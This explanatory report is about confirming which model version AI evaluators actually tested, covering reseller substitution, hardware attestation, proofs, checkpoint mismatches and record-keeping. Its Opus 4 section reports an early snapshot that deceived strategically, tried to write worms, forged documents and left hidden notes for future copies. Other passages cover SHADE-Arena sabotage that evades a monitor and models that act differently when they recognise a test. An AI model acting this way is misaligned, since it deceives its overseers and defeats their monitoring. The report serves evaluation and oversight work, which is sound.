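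They examined 24 endpoints from three of these services with LLMmap, a program that sends chosen prompts and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. If all 24 endpoints had been honest and the error rate was similar on the real services, LLMmap would have flagged about one of them.

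An endpoint could match the right model and still behave differently from the official one. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly on all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37 per cent there, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. For example, the services may have used the right weights with less reasoning or a shorter output limit. Under one jailbreak, the same model's answers received a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk.

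Comparing a reseller's answers with reference answers from the official API can expose a reseller that serves a different model, but it can't verify the official API itself. If the developer served the wrong checkpoint there, the reference answers would come from that checkpoint too. Comparing a container's label with a certificate from the same supplier has the same weakness. Log probabilities don't solve the problem, because an evaluator needs the weights to know what the values should be.

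### Reports signed by the hardware

A provider that is willing to cooperate can offer stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including software controlled by its administrators. It can produce a signed report of what it has loaded, a process called remote attestation. For a language model, the process might work like this:

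1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it into the isolated area. Engineers call the resulting digest a measurement.
2. That software loads and hashes the weights. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this once at startup and uses the same digest for every answer.
3. The graphics processor produces its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's system encrypts the link between the two processors, and that the graphics processor releases its session keys only after the reports pass the checks.
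4. The hardware signs the measurements with a key that the provider can't extract. The signed data also include a random number from the evaluator, which stops the provider from reusing an old report.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the expected values, which *EnclaveX* (2026) calls "golden measurements".

A report about one server does not show that this server answered the evaluator's request, because a router might have sent the request elsewhere or a fallback model might have replied. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* addresses this with a signed record that links each output to the model's digest, the input and the system prompt.

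Running a model in a TEE now reduces performance only slightly. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a loss below 7 per cent for most language model requests on NVIDIA's Hopper processors, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. When Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model handling 64 requests at once, the TEE reduced its output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, but users waited 16 per cent longer for the first token.

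### Whom the evaluator still has to trust

Attestation shifts much of the trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer, whose keys and design have to be sound. Physical security also matters, because the provider or its cloud company houses the machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes a trend toward TEEs that have very little overhead but give up resistance to physical attacks. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from TEEs through side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use.

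The expected values are harder to establish for closed models. An evaluator can build a public program and calculate the right digest, but has to get the digest of a secret program from the developer. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the evaluator can then confirm only that something with this digest is running. The evaluator can establish that the same weights answered every request, but has to rely on the developer to say what those weights are.

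The software inside the TEE can also be faulty. Anthropic's token-picking fault in 2025 was in code that the company had deliberately installed, so the digest in an attestation report would have matched the expected value.

Finally, outsiders can't impose attestation. According to *From Models to Services*, customers can't turn on a TEE or check its reports unless the provider lets them.

### Running an evaluation inside a TEE

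*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) demonstrated attestation on an actual evaluation. The developer and the evaluator each send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. The TEE hashes the model, the evaluation code and the questions, runs the test, and signs a record that links these hashes to the score. The record goes into a public log. Someone who later uses the model through a TEE can get evidence that each answer came from weights with the same hash as the tested model.

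The researchers ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They used a type of TEE on Amazon's cloud that had no graphics processor, which made the test slow and expensive:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
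| Graphics processor without TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

An agent evaluation that generated 5 million tokens would take about a month at 1.84 tokens per second. The test was slow mainly because it ran without a graphics processor, so newer hardware should make such tests far more practical.

To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge test, while a 16-bit version run on the graphics processor with a different context size scored 58.9 per cent. Their system can certify that the rounded copy came from the original weights, but the copy's score could underestimate what the original can do.

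Imamura proposes a related system for secret software. One TEE builds a program from its source code, and another runs automated checks on the same code. Both sign reports containing the code's digest, so an outsider can link the program to the results without seeing the code. Imamura has tested the checking step on a small Python program. The design could also accept a model's weights, but he has not built that version.

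A developer could still run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that the people relying on the results specify in advance which audits they require. For a dangerous capability test, this would mean fixing the tasks, the scaffold and the token budget before the developer sees any scores.

### Mathematical proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a model, the statement could be that the provider knows a set of weights with digest *h*, and that running the model with these weights on input *x* gives output *y*. The evaluator sees *h*, *x*, *y* and the proof, but not the weights.

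To make the proof, the provider rewrites the model's computation as a very long series of simple arithmetic steps. Software then produces a proof that the steps are consistent with the digest, the input and the output. If the proof system is secure, nobody can feasibly make a valid proof of a false statement. The evaluator has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not the provider's computers or their manufacturer.

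The proof covers the system prompt, the random choice of tokens and any safety filter only if the provider includes them in the statement. Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model's floating-point arithmetic. The proof then applies to the converted model, which may sometimes choose a different token than the model on the provider's ordinary servers would. As with attestation, the evaluator needs some other reason to believe that the digest *h* belongs to the named model.

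The main obstacle to these proofs is the computation they require. Gao and colleagues cited work from 2022 in which proving a single prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model, took 41 minutes. Researchers have since designed proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial. Schnabl and colleagues compared their TEE system with a 2024 system that uses such proofs to verify a model's outputs, and said the proofs were orders of magnitude slower.

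An evaluator could reduce the work by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The provider would first have to commit to all its answers, for example by publishing a hash of them, and the evaluator would then choose some at random. If another model had written 10 per cent of the answers, 30 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had written 1 per cent, a similar chance would take about 300 checks. This only works if the provider serves the converted model during the evaluation, since otherwise some genuine answers might fail the check too.

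### A signed statement from the developer

An evaluator who can get neither attestation nor proofs for a closed model has to take the developer's word for which model the evaluator tested. The developer can at least put this in writing, and should sign the statement digitally. A useful statement would give the snapshot label, the internal checkpoint label and the digests of the weights and the system prompt. It would also list the numerical precision, the safeguards, any fallback model and the dates of the test.

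Such a statement costs almost nothing, and it resembles a sponsor's own characterization of a test item under GLP.

The developer has to be well informed as well as honest. When its routing fault began in August 2025, Anthropic did not know about it, so an employee who signed a statement that month about how it was serving Claude Sonnet 4 could have been wrong in good faith. It is safer for the developer to give the digests before the test and sign a second statement afterwards, once its staff have checked the server logs.

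Including a digest makes the statement much easier to check later. The developer can usually publish a digest of the weights safely, because nobody could guess the billions of numbers in them. A short system prompt is easier to guess, so the developer should add a long random value to it before hashing and keep that value for a later inspector. If the statement also goes into a public log like the one Schnabl and colleagues used, neither side can change its date or contents unnoticed.

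Even if a regulator later finds that the archived weights match the digest, those weights may not have produced the answers the evaluator received. To investigate this, the regulator could use the archived weights to calculate how probable the evaluator's saved answers are, as API-TAIL does. The regulator wouldn't need further access to the service, but would need the system prompt and any hidden reasoning, because both affect the probabilities.

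Mei and colleagues designed their method for live services and have not tested it on archived evaluations. The method would probably detect a model from another family. But it almost never detected one deployment of an older Qwen release, so it might also miss a swap between two neighbouring checkpoints of the same model. To rule that out, the regulator would need reliable logs showing which checkpoint answered each request.

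## When the version tested is not the version released

Good logs can show which checkpoint an evaluator tested, but the developer may then release a different one. Evaluators often receive a version saved before training ends, and customers later get a different version under the same name. The evaluator's report can therefore be accurate about the version tested even though few people will use that version.

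### Why evaluators get early versions

Developers seldom stop work on a model while they wait for test results. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared on 7 April. The results in the card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise stated.

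Outside evaluators have less control over timing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what reports on dangerous capability evaluations should disclose, including the exact model version tested. They observe that companies write their model reports on tight commercial schedules and that evaluators often work under intense time pressure. An evaluator who insisted on the final weights might get only a few days with them before the release.

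Early testing also gives the developer time to fix what the evaluators find, for example by retraining the model if they report a serious fault a month before release. But the more the developer changes the model in response, the less the evaluation's results describe the released version.

Some tested versions were never meant for release. For example, developers test "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safeguards, to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

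Developers may also test several variants and publish the best result. McCaslin and colleagues cite research by Singh and others, who found that companies had sometimes tested multiple variants to overfit particular benchmarks, and they worry that the same could happen with safety tests. Even without overfitting, the best of several scores tends to overstate that variant's true performance. Suppose a developer runs ten variants on 100 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 62 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of the ten will on average be about 7 points too high. If the developer releases that variant, a fresh test will probably give a lower score, even though the weights are the same. If it releases another of the ten, the published score is both too high and from a different model.

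### What GLP does with a second batch

When a GLP study uses more than one batch, the OECD expects the laboratory to have characterization data for each batch and to keep separate records of its quantity, handling and storage. A certificate for the first batch does not cover the second, even if the same factory made both to the same recipe. The two samples of 2,4,5-T that Bionetics later compared show why. Both met the limit on dioxin, but one was followed by many more cleft palates than the other.

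The OECD also describes a case in which the laboratory has to make the test material again. Some medical devices can't go into an animal whole, so the laboratory soaks the device in a solvent and administers the extract. If it repeats the extraction, it may need to confirm that the new extract is equivalent to the old one. The OECD's examples of what to check are appearance, pH and osmolality, a measure of how much dissolved material the extract contains.

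These are quick checks on something the laboratory has already studied at length. They make sense because the device, the solvent and the procedure stay the same, so a large hidden difference is unlikely. Two checkpoints of a model, however, differ because someone deliberately continued to train it. A quick comparison can still be useful, but there are more possible differences to rule out.

The OECD's allowance for items in early development makes an early study legitimate, but the study's results are still not data on the finished product.

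### Two models called o3

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test its new reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 semi-private tasks, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize began calling the earlier one "o3-preview" and ran the released model on the same set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the new scores:

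| Model | Setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High effort | Too few answers to score |

Chance can't plausibly explain the 23-point gap between 75.7 and 53 per cent on 100 tasks (*z* is about 3.3). Missing answers can't explain it either. At medium effort, the released o3 answered only 93 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60 per cent.

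The high-effort runs are less conclusive. The model answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 per cent of those right, or about 30 tasks. Its full score could have been anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent, depending on the missing 63. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct, so 82 per cent probably overstates the full score, and it left these runs off its leaderboard.

ARC Prize reported that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and listed other differences. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers could not buy as much computation per answer as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on puzzles from the benchmark. ARC Prize described these in 2024 as 75 per cent of the public training set and in 2025 as 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which could be taken to include more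 puzzles.

Nobody has published a test that separates these causes. Computation may account for much of the difference. The released model's score rose 12 points when it went from low to medium effort, and the preview gained the same amount from 172 times the computation, so extra computation seems to help most when a model starts with little. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without the special training, so it could not say how much that training contributed.

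The preview's score was valid for the preview, but it would have misled someone who bought access to o3 in April expecting 76 per cent. A safety evaluator who made the same mistake would have overestimated the released model's capabilities, which usually leads to unnecessary precautions rather than harm.

### A warning about an early Opus 4

While developing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to test an early snapshot for a tendency towards sabotage. According to the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic published Apollo's summary, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It sometimes tried to write self-spreading worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and did not consider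 the snapshot capable of causing a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the early snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used a prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this omission was the only cause, and changed the training in several ways.

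Anthropic then released Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It believed the final model would behave roughly like its other deployed models in such scenarios, based partly on similar scenarios it had explored with its own automated auditing tool.

There is some evidence for this. In one of Anthropic's tests, a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as older Claude models. The test covered both versions and targeted the fault that Anthropic said explained most, but not all, of Apollo's findings. Repeating Apollo's own tests on the final model could have shown whether the remaining problems were gone too. Without that, readers had to take the word of Anthropic, which had trained the model, repaired it and run the follow-up tests.

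Training data can also make a test unreliable, because a model trained on the test's scenarios may not respond to them as it would to new ones. Another early checkpoint sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of Anthropic's research papers, apparently because its training data included about 150,000 transcripts from the research. Anthropic removed most of this behaviour by training the model to respond normally to the paper's prompts. But because the transcripts had been in the training data, Anthropic could not rely on evaluations related to that paper for Opus 4, although it had used them with earlier models.

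### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

In tests for dangerous capabilities, the worst mismatch is a released version that can do more than the tested one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this possibility with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", the simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI got access to later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

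In its first report, AISI called the tested model simply "Claude Mythos Preview" and mentioned its announcement on 7 April. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic gave to selected companies to help secure their software. Epoch AI takes AISI's newer checkpoint to be the April version. If that is right, AISI's first published results did not describe the model those companies were using.

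Twice as many successes looks like a big improvement, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test is suited to such small numbers. It takes the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and asks how they would fall between the two checkpoints if the version made no difference. The probability that exactly *k* of them belong to the earlier checkpoint is

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

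where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For *k* = 3 this gives 25,200 / 167,960, or 15.0 per cent. Adding the probabilities for 2, 1 and 0 brings the total to 18.5 per cent. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided *p* is about 0.37. Two identical models would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

The result for Cooling Tower is also weak on its own. Epoch AI reports that every other model scored 0 out of 10 there. If that includes the earlier checkpoint, *p* is about 0.21. An exact test that combines both ranges, but compares scores only within each range, gives a *p* of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

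The counts don't show that the checkpoints were equally good, either. On The Last Ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, those 80 attempts could use 8 billion tokens. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt would need fewer attempts, because a step count gives more information than whether the attempt succeeded.

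Even a clear difference would not necessarily have come from the weights. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in both rounds but does not say whether the scaffold and sampling settings were also the same.

AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. Epoch AI's evidence supports this. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. This helps explain a public dispute over whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5, since some participants had looked at results for the early version. However, the two intervals overlap, and the index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not fully independent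 of the counts above.

Anyone deciding whether to restrict the newer checkpoint doesn't need the statistics, because it completed Cooling Tower. They matter to someone who wants to use the earlier checkpoint's failure as evidence about the newer one. Even for the checkpoint that failed, ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

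Behaviour can improve while capability rises. In one test, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued attempts to compromise research in 12 per cent of cases, and the later checkpoint did so in 7 per cent. A reason for carrying over a hacking result from one checkpoint to the next would therefore not automatically apply to a sabotage result.

### How to argue that two versions are equivalent

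To apply an old result to a new version, a developer has to show that the new version is close enough to the old one for the decision at hand. It could do this by stating an acceptable margin of difference, running a set of bridging tasks on both versions, and listing what changed.

The margin is the largest difference between the old and new versions that would not matter. It depends on how far the old result was from the threshold at which the developer would act. Suppose the developer would restrict a model that solves 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A rise of 10 points would be tolerable if the old version solved 30 per cent, but not if it solved 45 per cent, because the new version would then exceed the threshold.

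The developer then runs both versions on the bridging tasks, with the same scaffold, settings and budget. If only the old version solves *b* of the *n* tasks, and only the new version solves *c*, the estimated rise is

d = (c − b) / n

and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

The new version passes if *d* + 1.645 × SE, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, is below the margin. Suppose that, of 300 tasks, only the old version solves 15, only the new version solves 21, and the two versions get the same result on the other 264. The estimated rise, *d*, is 2 points, and the upper end of the interval is 5.3. The new version would pass with a margin of 10 points and narrowly fail with a margin of 5, so the developer should choose the margin before seeing the results.

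This test suits safety decisions because it requires evidence before the old result can carry over to the new version. A small sample makes it easy to report "no difference" in an ordinary significance test, but here it widens the interval, so the new version fails. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints did not differ significantly on The Last Ones (*p* = 0.37), but a rise of 60 points was still possible, so no sensible margin would let the old result carry over.

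Narrower margins require more tasks. If the two versions have the same ability and differ on 12 per cent of tasks by chance, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 300 tasks with a margin of 5 points and about 1,850 with a margin of 2 points.

The tasks must also be hard enough to show an improvement. AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A better version could only match that result, so a comparison on those tasks would wrongly find the two equivalent. Epoch AI similarly says that some of the confusion over GPT-5.5 arose because several of the benchmarks people first used to compare the models were nearly saturated. Bridging tasks should include some that the old version usually fails.

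The developer can use the list of changes to choose tasks. For o3, suitable choices would have been a test at equal computation and another on puzzles unlike those in the training data. For Opus 4, a mathematics test would have been pointless because the change was a repair to how the model treats system prompts. But a developer can list only the changes it knows about. Anthropic did not realise that a dataset was missing from Opus 4's training until it investigated the bad behaviour, so evaluators should also include some tasks unrelated to the listed changes.

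Small changes can add up. If a developer makes five updates and each scores within 5 points of the version before it, the last version could score up to 25 points above the original. To catch this, the developer should compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation.

### From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1

Anthropic (2025) made a less formal argument of this kind in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The report was about Claude Opus 4, but by the time Anthropic finished it, the company had also released Opus 4.1. It therefore picked out 13 claims that its conclusion depended on and that a new model might plausibly invalidate, and considered whether each still held.

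For six of the claims, Anthropic said only that the release of Opus 4.1 changed nothing. Most of these concern conditions outside the model, such as whether a major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions or how hard it would be to steal the weights, so checking them doesn't require running the new model.

Other claims did require tests. Anthropic ran what it called a lightweight audit of Opus 4.1, using its automated auditor and two sets of misbehaviour tests. In one set, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while a second model monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4 had succeeded without being caught in 26 per cent of attempts when it could reason in private, and in none when the monitor could read its extended reasoning. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 was no more concerning, and it expected the two models to behave similarly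 because of how it had built Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) also covers Opus 4.1's refusals, bias, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and tendency to cheat on tasks.

The list of claims is the best part of this argument, because a critic can see exactly which one to attack. The evidence for some of them is weaker. Anthropic did not state a margin, so readers can't tell how much worse Opus 4.1 could have been before the argument failed. It also redacted some details of how much more capable the new model was, so an outsider would struggle to judge from the published report whether the improvement was as moderate as Anthropic described.

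Anthropic also said it did not think the report applied straightforwardly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, partly because both were more likely to notice when someone was testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so the same audit score would be weaker evidence that it behaves well in ordinary use.

### What makes a new test due

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its previous Risk Report, the policy, as quoted in the Mythos Preview system card, requires the company to publish a discussion of how the new model's capabilities and propensities affect that report's analysis.

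This passage requires a discussion, not a particular test. Anthropic still needs some test results to know whether the condition applies, since it can't call a model significantly more capable without measuring it. The passage doesn't specify how large an improvement counts as significant or who decides. The answer was obvious for Mythos Preview, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a checkpoint that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts is significantly more capable than one that succeeds in 3.

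A trigger based only on capability can also miss changes in behaviour. The early Opus 4 snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts much more readily than the final model did. An update that brought this fault back would need a new test even if the model was no more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a milder example, because the problem Anthropic raised was the model's awareness of tests. The policy mentions propensities, but in the passage Anthropic quotes, they come up only after greater capability has triggered the discussion.

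The quoted duty begins with a release, but Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before outside partners got the model. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed widespread internal use, which it had not done for any earlier model. The early checkpoint was the right one to test for claims about what a model might do inside the company.

An old conclusion can also fail when the model has not changed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to reduced certainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to anything new in Fable 5.1. Checking only for differences between versions would therefore have left the old rating in place.

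Repeating the full evaluation whenever the hash of the weights changes would be too strict, because even a trivial edit changes the hash and a full evaluation can take weeks. A developer could instead run the bridging tasks whenever the hash changes, and repeat the full evaluation only if the new version does not stay within the margin. Changes to the system prompt or to filters outside the weights would need a separate trigger, because they don't change the hash.

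## What to record and what to keep

To compare a new version of a model with the one evaluators tested, a developer has to know which version that was and still have a copy. Several groups have published lists of what to record about a tested model. Nearly all the lists are voluntary, and an evaluator could follow any of them without identifying the exact weights.

### What the current documents require

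STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, has 28 criteria. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. To earn half a point for the criterion on model versions, a report must state whether any tested version was identical to the released one, whether each version had its full safeguards, and which version produced each result. If evaluators tested only earlier or alternative versions, the report must also estimate how those versions differed in capability from the released model to earn the full point.

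The estimate can be very rough, because no established method exists. A developer could run both versions on the same benchmark, but a brief description in words also counts. "We trained the model for three more weeks and expect little effect on its capabilities" would probably earn the full point.

McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer for an invented model, Apex 2.7. The answer lists the tested versions and gives each a timestamp accurate to the second. Outsiders couldn't check these timestamps against the files the way they could check a hash.

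Another criterion covers the safeguards in place during the test and any attempts to get around them. Readers need to know whether each score came from a version with or without safeguards, because the version without them doesn't always show the most the model can do. On two chemical and biological evaluations of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing may also make it less capable.

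STREAM also covers prompts, tools, scaffolds, sampling settings and token limits. These details must appear in the report itself, so a company that gives its token limit only in a separate blog post gets no credit for it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the commit ID of the evaluation code and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. It doesn't ask them to say how the tested version differs from the released one, perhaps because it wrote its guidance for outside evaluators, who may not know what the developer will release.

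The Network drew heavily on the draft guide NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers documenting an evaluation's settings, tracking its results and sharing its details. It treats the release of transcripts, which show everything the model wrote and did, as an emerging practice. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reported that NIST has also drafted templates for publicly documenting models and datasets, with comments open until 16 September 2026.

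*Evaluation Cards*, which puts published results into a common format, has a much shorter list of the minimum needed to rerun a test: the temperature and the output limit, plus the scaffold, plan and limits if the test involves an agent.

| Fact about the tested model | STREAM | International Network | *Evaluation Cards*, minimum fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Difference from the released version | Yes | No | No |
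| Provider | No | Yes | No |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | Yes | Mostly leaves agents to other guides | Yes, for agents |
| Commit ID of the evaluation code | No | Yes | No |
| Full logs | No | Yes | No |
| Hash of the weights | No | No | No |
| Retained copy of the weights | No | No | No |

The last two rows are the nearest equivalents of GLP's batch number and retained sample. National laws make the GLP rules binding, but STREAM, the Network's guidance, the NIST drafts and *Evaluation Cards* are voluntary.

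The European Union comes closest to legally requiring a record of the model tested. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with a chapter on safety and security. As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires developers to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and that the results are valid both within the test and beyond it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory would struggle to demonstrate reproducibility without a good record of the model, since nobody can repeat a test on an unidentified checkpoint.

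### How often published results include these facts

*Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. At least one of the minimum fields was missing from 96.5 per cent of them, the output limit from 95.6 per cent and the temperature from 93.9 per cent. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were always missing.

In 180 cases, both the developer and someone else had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the others contained 16.6 per cent.

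These figures may make reporting look worse than it is. *Evaluation Cards* gets some of its data by converting files and copying leaderboards, which could easily miss a setting that a developer mentions in a long PDF. Some providers also don't let customers choose the temperature, so those customers may have no temperature to report.

However, the count doesn't include the model version, so a result could pass with only a product name. The software also merges names it treats as the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". This makes scores easier to find, but it could combine results from different weights, because "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot, while OpenAI pointed "gpt-4" at different snapshots over time.

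Only 1.8 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 sets of results in which several organisations had used the same scoring rule, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5 per cent threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation. Others may come from different versions, settings or scaffolds, but readers can't tell which when the reports omit these details.

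### What the software logs by itself

Programs such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot can write most of the record automatically, since they log results as they query a model. The International Network recommends keeping every input and output, along with what the agent did to its environment. Metadata such as timestamps, token counts and model names should accompany the logs. If a second model grades the answers, evaluators should keep its logs too.

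The Network also advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, and to note which settings they tried and discarded. Without these labels, someone who finds thirty runs with different scores in the archive can't tell whether the evaluator reported the right one or the most convenient one.

For a hosted model, the software can log only what it sends and receives. It can record that it requested a temperature of 1, but not whether the server used that setting. It can also record the model name in each response and the token count for hidden reasoning, but the provider supplies both, and the evaluator can't check the count because it never sees the tokens. When Anthropic's router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in 2025, an evaluator's log would presumably have shown the correct model name for each of those requests.

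Evaluators who run the weights on their own computers can log far more, including the hash of every file, the numerical precision, the type of processor and the version of the serving software.

### A record for an invented evaluation

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing an invented model, Heron 3. It asks an outside evaluator to test whether a criminal who had got around the model's filters could use it to break into a company's web servers. The developer has promised to restrict Heron 3 if the model succeeds in at least 50 per cent of attempts. The evaluator has 400 tasks and follows the Network's rule of thumb, using 280 of them (70 per cent) to improve its prompts and scaffold and keeping the other 120 for the reported score.

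In the table below, "observed" means that the evaluator set or measured something itself, and "stated" means that it relied on the developer.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | `heron-3-eval-2` | Observed |
| Name in the responses | `heron-3-eval-2` every time | Observed |
| Checkpoint | Training run 7, step 88,000 | Stated |
| Hash of the weights | Digest received before the test | Stated |
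| Relation to the release | Three weeks of refusal training still to come | Stated |
| Difference in hacking ability from the release | No measurement | Unknown |
| Numerical precision | 8 bits | Stated |
| Serving software and processors | Developer declined to say | Unknown |
| System prompt sent | 212 words, file archived | Observed |
| Text added by the developer | None | Stated |
| Temperature and top-p requested | 1 and 0.95 | Observed |
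| Reasoning effort requested | "High" | Observed |
| Hidden reasoning | 310,000 tokens per attempt on average | Stated |
| Safety classifiers | Off | Stated |
| Refusals | 14 of 600 attempts | Observed |
| Fallback model | None | Stated |
| Scaffold | Commit ID and container digest archived | Observed |
| Tools | Command line with an ordinary account, no internet | Observed |
| Budget | 5 attempts at each of 120 tasks, up to 20 million tokens per attempt | Observed |
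| Dates | 2 to 10 March, with the time of every request | Observed |
| Faults in the service | None known | Stated |
| Check for drift | 9 of 20 fixed tasks solved at the start, 8 of 20 at the end | Observed |
| Score | 246 of 600 attempts, or 41% (95% interval 34 to 48) | Observed |
| Retention of the weights | Five years after the model is withdrawn | Stated |
| Who may re-test | Government evaluators, on the developer's computers | Stated |

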